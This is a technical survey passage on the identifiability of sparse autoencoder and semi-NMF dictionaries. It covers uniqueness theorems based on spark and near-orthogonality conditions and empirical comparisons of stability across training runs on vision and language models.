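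Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, use these atoms to show how an encoder can fail. They consider autoencoders without biases or an L1 penalty, whose encoder is the transpose of the decoder. With the true atoms as its decoder, such an autoencoder maps the point with true code (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) to the code (0.3, 0, 0). Part of the problem is that the point has more than one exact code. Subtracting 0.3 from every entry of the true code gives (0.4, 0.2, 0), which is sparser and reconstructs the same point. The encoder's output is also wrong in a separate way, because it does not reconstruct the point.

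Cui and colleagues prove that this kind of autoencoder recovers the true factors, uniquely up to order, in the limit where each factor is almost never active, provided no two atoms have a positive inner product. In that limit, active factors almost always occur alone. The condition on the atoms limits the size of the dictionary, because a d-dimensional space can contain at most 2d nonzero vectors with no positive inner products between them. In 768 dimensions that is 1,536 atoms, far fewer than most sparse autoencoders have.

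*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) offers a reason why a classifier's activations would have a dictionary with a large spark. In its model, the labels depend on k-sparse factors only through a smaller set of linear measurements, whose matrix has spark above 2k. If the network has enough dimensions, then at the optimum the part of its activations that the classifier uses is a linear function of the factors. The matrix of that function has the same null vectors as the measurement matrix, and therefore the same spark.

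By contrast, some networks have exactly as many neurons as factors. When the factors are independent and have exponential distributions within each class, each neuron in such a network represents one factor if activations are nonnegative, average squared activity is as low as possible, and a convention fixes the scale. This result needs no spark condition because there are no null vectors to exclude.

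### Codes that work for every suitable dictionary

A large spark makes the codes unique once the dictionary is known. To recover the dictionary as well, the data must contain enough combinations of latents. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove a theorem that comes close to a condition on the codes alone. For r latents with at most k active at once, there is a fixed set of

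k·C(r, k)²

codes that works for every dictionary with spark above 2k, where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of r. Any other dictionary with r atoms that reproduces the data with k-sparse codes is the same up to order and scale. The competing dictionary does not itself have to satisfy the spark condition.

The construction places k·C(r, k) codes on every possible support, with any k codes on the same support linearly independent. The proof has two parts:

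1. A competitor has only C(r, k) supports of size k available. So, of the data points that share a true support S, at least k must also share a support T in the competitor. These k points span the space of the atoms in S, so the atoms in T must span the same space.
2. This matches the k-dimensional spaces of the two dictionaries. Where two true supports differ in a single latent, their spaces intersect in the space of the k − 1 atoms they share. Repeating the step matches smaller and smaller sets until only lines remain, and each line fixes one atom up to scale.

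The theorem applies to semi-NMF without change. One can choose all the entries on the supports to be positive, and the proof already allows alternative factorizations with codes of either sign, so requiring nonnegative codes only rules out some of those alternatives.

For 10 latents with 5 active, the construction uses 317,520 data points. Hillar and Sommer also show that, for any given dictionary with spark above 2k, k + 1 random codes per support are enough with probability one. In this example that is 1,512 points, the same number as in the earlier theorem by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein. A sparse autoencoder with 4,096 latents and 40 active has about 3 × 10⁹⁶ possible supports, so even one data point per support is impossible.

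Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, remove the need to observe every support. Their result requires that the observed supports have equal size, that every latent belong to the same number of them, and that the supports containing a given latent have only that latent in common. For example, arranging the r latents in a circle and using only runs of k neighbours gives r supports. With these supports, the 10-latent case needs 10,090 points. The number of points needed per support still grows with C(r, k), because the proof must cover every support that a competing factorization could use.

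Their condition on the atoms is also weaker, since only the atoms in the union of any two observed supports must be linearly independent. They give an example with six atoms, e₁ to e₅ and e₁ + e₃ + e₅, where the observed supports are neighbouring pairs around a circle. The spark condition fails for k = 2 because e₁, e₃, e₅ and their sum are dependent. But no two observed supports together contain all four of these atoms, so the data still determine the dictionary.

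In this example, a new data point can still have more than one signed code. The point e₁ + e₃ is the sum of two atoms, and it is also the sixth atom minus the fifth. If the codes must be nonnegative, only the first description is valid.

Garfinkle and Hillar also cover noise and a wrong guess at the number of latents. If the noise is small enough, the error in the atoms grows at most in proportion to the noise. If 10 true latents are active in neighbouring pairs and the fitted dictionary has 12 atoms, it contains at least 8 of the true ones, given enough data. With more points per support, the guarantee also covers choosing the fit with the fewest nonzeros in its codes, so there is no need to cap each fitted code at k nonzeros.

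The condition on supports fails when one latent is active only where another is. For example, if "dog" is active only where "animal" is, every support that contains "dog" also contains "animal", so "dog" is not the only latent those supports share. Adding atoms or dimensions cannot fix this.

### The same dictionary with different codes

Nelson and colleagues prove that agreement on the dictionary does not imply agreement on the codes. Their dictionary contains the coordinate vectors e₁, …, e_k and two more atoms in the plane of the last two, proportional to

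e_(k−1) + κe_k  and  κe_(k−1) + e_k,

for some κ between 0 and 1. Any further atoms lie in the span of the first k. Each pair spans the same plane, so one can replace the last two coordinate vectors by the new atoms in every code. The reconstruction stays the same and the code still has at most k nonzeros. For any encoder that uses this plane, there is therefore another that is just as accurate but selects different latents on some inputs.

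The proof allows negative codes, which semi-NMF forbids. With κ = ½, for example, the vector e_(k−1) alone becomes about 1.49 times the first new atom minus 0.75 times the second. With nonnegative codes, the new atoms can replace the old ones only for points between the two new atoms. For those points, the L1 penalty is lower with the new atoms because their directions are closer to the data's.

A different example gives the same conclusion for nonnegative codes, and sparsity does not resolve it. Take the atoms

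(1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (−1, 0, 1), (0, −1, 1),

the corners of a square. With three data points inside each side, the facet-based conditions of Abdolali and Gillis determine all four atoms. But the centre (0, 0, 1) is halfway between either pair of opposite corners, so it has the codes (½, 0, ½, 0) and (0, ½, 0, ½). Both have two nonzeros and the same norm-weighted L1 penalty. Every interior point off the diagonals also has two different codes with three active latents, again with equal penalties.

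Two autoencoders could therefore learn this dictionary perfectly and still activate different latents for most interior points. If we label a latent by the inputs that activate it, its label could differ between the two autoencoders, although steering with its atom would have the same effect.

### Near-orthogonality where it matters

To make the codes stable, Nelson and colleagues start from the restricted isometry property, a condition from the theory of compressed sensing. It requires small sets of atoms to be nearly orthogonal, so that a sparse code and its reconstruction have similar lengths:

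(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Wz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

If this holds for every z with at most 2k nonzeros and some δ < 1, the spark exceeds 2k. Unlike the spark, δ measures how far sets of at most 2k atoms are from linear dependence.

The usual property covers all sets of atoms of a given size, which are far too many to check. Nelson and colleagues' *approximate* version covers only unions of the supports of two observed data points. This is Garfinkle and Hillar's relaxation with a margin added. The approximate version fails in the opening example because the supports {1, 2} and {3} both occur and their three atoms are dependent.

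For a set S of unit-norm atoms, they measure the departure from orthogonality by

R(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ_{i≠j} cos²θ_ij,

where i and j run over S. For 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, R is about 0.10 and δ about 0.75. On activations from the language model Pythia-160M, with 40 active latents, their TopK autoencoder had an R of 0.183. An autoencoder with signed codes had the same value, and adding R to its training loss reduced it to 0.114.

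A low R does not guarantee the property, because R is an average and δ depends on the worst direction. If two of the 80 atoms are identical, they contribute only 0.025 to R, but they are linearly dependent, so δ is at least 1.

Their identifiability theorem combines this property with two assumptions about the codes:

- **Rich supports.** For every latent, two observed supports have only that latent in common.
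- **Diverse observations.** On each observed support, the codes fill a region with positive volume in k dimensions.

Nelson and colleagues also assumed that any two latents appear in some pair of disjoint supports, but their formal proof shows that this assumption is unnecessary. If two autoencoders of the same size both meet the conditions and have small enough reconstruction errors, their atoms match up to order and sign, within an error that vanishes as the reconstruction error ε goes to zero. The codes then match as well, and the match is exact for exact factorizations.

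The proof follows the same route as Hillar and Sommer's, with angles in place of equalities. A diverse set of data points that share a support in both autoencoders forces the two spaces to be nearly the same. The spaces of two supports that share only latent i are well separated apart from the line through w_i, so their counterparts in the other autoencoder must also share exactly one latent, whose atom lies close to that line. The resulting bound on the distance between matched atoms is

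2(1 + 2/α)·2√k·ε / (ζ√(1 − δ)),  where α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²),

and ζ measures how diverse the shared data points are.

The original diversity assumption was too weak. Nelson and colleagues discovered this after the paper was accepted, when they formalised the proof in the proof checker Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra. Points that are diverse within one support of the first autoencoder might be split among many supports of the second, so that no support of the second contains a diverse set. A region with positive volume prevents this, because at least one of the finitely many pieces it is split into must also have positive volume.

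This repair makes the theorem's constants extremely small. The proof divides the volume by the number of possible supports and then takes roughly a k-th power. With 4,096 latents and 40 active, the permitted reconstruction error is less than 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ of the largest possible code length. The theorem therefore describes the limit of exact reconstruction but guarantees nothing at the error levels of real autoencoders.

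Nelson and colleagues regard a failure of diversity as pathological. It would occur if an autoencoder used k latents to describe data that vary in fewer than k directions. That may not be unusual for language models. If a concept's activations lie on a low-dimensional curve or surface, a TopK autoencoder that always uses 40 latents could easily use more latents than there are directions in which the activations vary.

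The theorem also places conditions on both autoencoders, whereas Hillar and Sommer's theorem restricts only the true dictionary and covers any competitor with sparse enough codes. Under the present theorem, a competitor whose atoms are nearly dependent can fit the data equally well without contradicting the result. Near-orthogonality is therefore part of the rule for choosing among factorizations, much as separability was when every competing factorization had to satisfy it. It helps recover the true atoms only if those that occur together are far from dependent, and the atoms for related concepts may not be.

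### What survives within one small support

Consider only the data points that use a particular set S of s latents. If the s atoms are independent and the codes span all s dimensions, these points form an ordinary semi-NMF with as many atoms as their rank. Suppose a competitor also describes the whole group with s atoms, from a set T. Then the two sets of atoms span the same space, and an s×s mixing matrix Q_S relates them:

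H'_T = Q_S H_S,  W_S = W'_T Q_S.

The rows of Q_S must lie in the dual cone of the group's codes, and the angles between the atoms again do not affect which matrices are admissible. The earlier test for mixing, which computes Q_S from the two dictionaries, also works within the group.

The conditions for choosing among these matrices are harder to meet. If every latent in S is active at every point of the group, the codes contain no zeros, so they are neither separable nor sufficiently scattered. For example, the codes (2, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2) determine the plane of the two atoms but not the atoms themselves. TopK usually produces such groups because it gives almost every data point exactly k active latents.

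If latents 1 and 3 are active together in a second group, that group determines another plane, and the two planes meet in the line through w_1. Because the codes are nonnegative, they also determine the direction along that line. The theorems for overcomplete dictionaries therefore rely on overlaps between supports, instead of the zeros within a single cone of codes that the earlier theorems used.

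With a ReLU or JumpReLU autoencoder, the number of active latents varies, so a group can also include points that use only part of S. If each latent in S is sometimes active alone, the group's codes are separable. If the codes are sufficiently scattered, the least-volume rule recovers the group's atoms from all sets of s atoms that describe the group. This comparison must be limited to sets of s atoms, because an alternative dictionary with spare latents could still include a separate atom for a common combination.

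All of this requires data points that share a support in both dictionaries. Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million activations, but there are 3 × 10⁹⁶ possible supports, so groups of points with exactly the same 40 active latents may be rare. Groups defined by a few latents are larger, but their points also use other latents. One would first have to subtract the contributions of those other latents, which requires knowing their atoms.

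## What repeated training runs show

Checking sufficient scattering exactly is infeasible for dictionaries with thousands of atoms, but researchers can easily train the same model twice and compare the results. However, two runs can disagree even when the best factorization is unique, because training may stop at different local minima. They can also agree when it is not unique, either because they started from the same initialization or because their atoms are so similar that almost any pairing scores well.

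### Semi-NMF looks stable on images

*Archetypal SAE* compares several ways of learning 2,000 atoms from the 768-dimensional activations of the vision model DINOv2, where about 90% of the code entries are zero. Each method was run four times, with a different random seed each time. Stability is the average cosine between the atoms of two runs after Hungarian matching. A stability of 0.5 could mean that half the atoms recur exactly and the rest are orthogonal to their partners, or that every pair is 60 degrees apart.

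In the table, R² is the share of variance the reconstruction explains, and the last column comes from a separate test with known objects. The archetypal autoencoder is the paper's own proposal. Its atoms must be weighted averages of data points, though small deviations are allowed.

| Method | R² | Stability | Coherence | Stable rank | Known objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 autoencoder | 0.84 | 0.710 | 0.838 | 86.8 | 0.80 |
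| TopK autoencoder | 0.90 | 0.542 | 0.728 | 141.6 | 0.81 |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 0.90 | 0.539 | 0.560 | 128.0 | 0.80 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.67 | 0.925 | 0.999 | 5.38 | 0.83 |
| Archetypal autoencoder (relaxed) | 0.89 | 0.927 | 0.973 | 5.89 | 0.94 |

The gap between 0.925 and 0.710 must come from something other than semi-NMF being identifiable and ordinary autoencoders not, such as the encoder, the strength of the penalty, the optimiser or the starting point. The theory does not predict such a difference in identifiability, since 2,000 atoms in 768 dimensions are linearly dependent. The semi-NMF also had an L1 penalty, so it shared both its form and its type of penalty with the L1 autoencoder. The poorer fit may matter too, because two runs that explain only 67% of the variance can agree on the strongest patterns without having to capture the weaker ones.

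Near-duplicate atoms are another possible explanation. The semi-NMF dictionary has a coherence (largest cosine between two atoms) of 0.999, so some pair is less than 3 degrees apart. Suppose a dictionary had 100 groups of 20 atoms, with a cosine of 0.93 between members of a group. Two runs that found the same groups would have a stability of about 0.93 even if each placed its atoms at random within them. Duplicates also leave the codes undetermined, because any split of a coefficient between two identical atoms gives the same reconstruction.

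The published figures are compatible with this explanation but do not prove it. A single pair of atoms can produce a coherence of 0.999. The stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them, describes the whole dictionary. At a stable rank of 5.38, one direction accounts for 19% of the atoms' total squared length, compared with 0.7% for TopK. A shared direction makes unrelated atoms look more alike, but for unit-norm atoms the average cosine over all pairs can't exceed 1 divided by the stable rank, which is 0.19 here. The shared direction alone therefore can't explain a stability of 0.925.

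The remaining explanations are tight groups of atoms, a shared starting point and genuine agreement. Measuring how close each atom is to its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary would help distinguish the first explanation from the other two. The paper does not state how semi-NMF was initialised.

### A test with known objects

Since stable factors can still be wrong, the paper also tests the methods on images with known contents. It uses twelve sets of collages, each showing four different objects from a list of 9 to 20 types, such as gems or flowers. Each method learned one latent per object type from the activations of 2,000 images. The score for object j is the best accuracy that any single latent i achieves with any threshold t:

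max over i and t of P((z_i > t) = y_j),

where y_j records whether the object is present. Semi-NMF averaged 0.83 on DINOv2 and TopK 0.81, so semi-NMF's much higher stability came with little advantage in finding the objects. Both scores are also less impressive than they look. Always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with 9 types and 80% of the time with 20.

This test is closer to the setting of the uniqueness theorems, because it has far fewer latents than dimensions. Suppose each of c object types contributed the same amount wherever it appeared, and every set of four occurred equally often. The codes would be all the vectors with four ones and c − 4 zeros. No code would be pure, but no object would make up more than a quarter of any code, so the dual cone would have the edges ¼𝟏 − e_k as well as the axes. These edges lie strictly inside C* when

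(c − 4)² > c + 8,

which simplifies to (c − 1)(c − 8) > 0. The codes would therefore be sufficiently scattered whenever there are more than eight types, as in all twelve datasets.

If the activations were an exact linear mixture of independent atoms, the least-volume rule would then recover every object. The L1 rule would too if the atoms were also orthogonal and equally long. Semi-NMF's score of 0.83 suggests that at least one of these assumptions fails. The vision model may not represent a collage as the sum of its objects, or the atoms may be far from orthogonal. Standardising the activations, as the paper describes, would also centre them, which makes the atoms dependent.

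### When both runs start from the same place

The archetypal autoencoder appears to combine high stability with a good fit. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) argues that the stability comes from the starting point. Each atom is a weighted average of k-means centroids, and the initial weights make it equal to one centroid. All runs use the same centroids, so they start with identical dictionaries, although their encoders differ.

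Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability (agreement at the end of training) from stabilisation (convergence from different starting points). They trained pairs of autoencoders with 4,096 latents on activations from the language model Pythia-160M and tracked the average cosine distance from each atom to its nearest neighbour in the other run. For TopK autoencoders with random starts, the distance fell to about 0.17 after 50 million tokens. For archetypal autoencoders, it fell from 0.88 to only 0.35 with random starts and stayed at zero throughout training with the usual shared start.

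They also separated the shared start from the constraint on the atoms. The following stabilities are one minus the matched cosine distances they report:

| Training method | Stability, DINOv2 | Stability, Pythia-160M | R², DINOv2 | R², Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.567 | 0.800 | 0.573 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.757 | 0.830 | 0.542 | 0.758 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.932 | 0.888 | 0.570 | 0.914 |

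An ordinary TopK autoencoder that starts from the shared centroids is more stable and fits better than the archetypal one. The archetypal constraint is therefore not necessary for stability, and in these experiments it made the runs diverge more.

They also object to the cosine because, if the activations have a large mean, centroids near that mean all point in roughly the same direction from the origin. The average cosine between centroids was 0.298 for DINOv2 and 0.362 for Pythia-160M, and centring the data reduced both to almost zero. *Archetypal SAE* describes standardising the data, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in its public notebook or library.

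The evidence against the archetypal constraint is strong for the settings tested, but these covered only images of rabbits in one case and a single language-model layer in the other, without a search over training settings. The criticism also does not undermine the other results in *Archetypal SAE*. The archetypal autoencoder scored 0.94 on the known objects. With 32,000 atoms on the vision model ConvNeXt, the average cosine between each of the classifier's class directions and the closest atom was 0.56, compared with 0.17 for TopK. A shared starting point would not by itself make atoms match classifier weights.

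Brzozowski and Chung did not test semi-NMF, but k-means is a common way to initialise it, so the same problem could affect semi-NMF's score of 0.925. Repeating the experiment with independent random starts would show whether it does.

### Dictionaries from language models

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. The runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. Paulo and Belrose matched encoder rows and decoder columns separately between runs, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

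Two runs shared only 42% of their latents. For an autoencoder with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. With nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a given run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The share of unmatched latents fell as runs were added, but a curve that levels off above zero fitted this decline better than one that falls to zero, so some latents might remain unmatched however many runs are added.

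A latent can have an accurate description even if it has no counterpart in another run, so latents without counterparts are not necessarily noise. One such latent was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it was active. The latent matched to it in the other run had an alignment of only 0.10 with it and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

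Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. L1 autoencoders agreed more than TopK autoencoders, as they did on DINOv2. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should report such agreement routinely. They measure it by the average matched cosine. On synthetic data, they also compare the learned dictionary with the true one to check whether agreement rises with recovery. Brzozowski and Chung report that Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than L1, whereas Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. Differences in the number of latents that never activate may explain part of this conflict.

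Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, 2% of latents had a close match in the reference, and with 50 million, 29% did. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at these smaller sizes, so good reconstruction does not indicate that the atoms would stay the same with more data.

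More data cannot remove a true ambiguity in the factorization. Ghosh and colleagues prove that runs on different amounts of data converge to the same atoms, but they assume that training reaches the optimum and that all optima have the same atoms up to order. The second assumption is the uniqueness that the earlier theorems are meant to establish.

### The codes agree less than the dictionaries

Nelson and colleagues also compared the codes. They trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active, on Pythia-160M and matched the dictionaries between runs. For each input, they then divided the number of latents active in both runs by the number active in either.

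| Autoencoder | Average matched cosine | Overlap of active latents | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| Signed codes | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| Signed codes, penalty for non-orthogonal atoms | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| Same, with a five-step encoder | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that two runs share about 23 of the 40 latents active on a typical input. This is far above chance, but the remaining 17 have no active counterpart in the other run. On DINOv2, TopK had a similarity of 0.836 and an overlap of 0.519.

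The encoder is not the only cause. When Nelson and colleagues replaced it with a standard algorithm that builds a sparse code one atom at a time, the overlap for the TopK dictionaries fell to 0.350. The autoencoder with the best reconstruction also had the least consistent dictionary and codes. They attribute the inconsistency to optimisation difficulties, since its encoder is the most expressive of the four.

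Synthetic data generated from 4,096 random atoms with sparse signed codes show that differences between training runs do not prove non-uniqueness. Two TopK runs had an average matched cosine of only 0.606, partly because TopK codes cannot be negative. With signed codes and the five-step encoder, the matched cosine was 0.999 and the overlap 0.997. The data therefore appear to have determined the factors almost completely, even though the TopK runs learned different ones.

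For real activations, no such reference exists. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the many local minima of the loss, but mixing may also contribute. According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents cluster in low-dimensional subspaces that recur between runs. Either a mixing matrix relating the latents or several local minima within the same subspace would produce this pattern of different atoms with the same span.

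### Semi-NMF on language-model activations

Shafran and colleagues fitted semi-NMF with 100 to 400 latents to activations inside the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 small. The activations came from 200 sentences that a language model wrote to illustrate 20 concepts. These layers have thousands of neurons, so the atoms can be linearly independent. If they are, the mixing-matrix argument applies to the fitted product WH, even though WH only approximates the data.

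However, they also constrain the dictionary. After each update they keep only the largest 1% of the entries in each atom (5% for GPT-2) and set the rest to zero, while the codes only have to be nonnegative. To produce another valid solution, a mixing matrix would have to keep every atom this sparse as well as keep the codes nonnegative, and combining two atoms that use different neurons normally gives an atom with too many nonzero entries. Any uniqueness may therefore come from the sparsity of the dictionary rather than the nonnegativity of the codes.

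When the factorization is transposed, each neuron becomes a data point, and its row of W is a sparse signed code that lists the atoms it belongs to. With 1% of entries kept, a neuron belongs on average to one atom when there are 100 atoms and to four when there are 400. The conditions for counting nonzeros would apply to these memberships. Related features do share neurons. The atoms for the seven weekdays shared a core group of neurons, but each also had neurons that none of the others used. Amplifying the core group raised the model's scores for all seven day names, while amplifying one day's own neurons mainly raised that day's score.

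Shafran and colleagues also compared starting the algorithm at random, from a singular value decomposition and from k-means. They measured how well each feature separates sentences written to fit its description from neutral ones, and how well adding it steers the model towards the described concept.

| Start | Detection, layer 0 | Detection, layer 18 | Steering, layer 23 | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
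| Random | 2.99 | 2.35 | 0.45 | 3,325 |
| Singular value decomposition | 2.76 | 2.26 | 0.41 | 2,474 |
| k-means | 2.55 | 2.45 | 0.47 | 1,484 |

The differences in quality are small compared with the spread between features, and k-means is the fastest. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to initialisation, which is true of its average performance. But they did not match the features from different starts, and two different sets of features can score equally well, so the comparison does not test uniqueness.

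None of these studies appears to test whether the codes of real neural activations are separable or sufficiently scattered. Nelson and colleagues come closest by measuring whether latents that occur together are nearly orthogonal, but this is a property of the dictionary rather than the codes.

A good first step would be to search the semi-NMF codes for pure tokens and nested supports. With 100 latents, this can be done in a single pass, though the exact scattering check would probably be too slow. The tests would need a tolerance because the algorithm's multiplicative updates usually shrink entries towards zero without reaching it. If two runs from different random starts gave independent atoms that span nearly the same space, one could also compute the mixing matrix Q = W'⁺W. This would reveal mixing between the runs, which can be present even when their detection and steering scores are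 similar.
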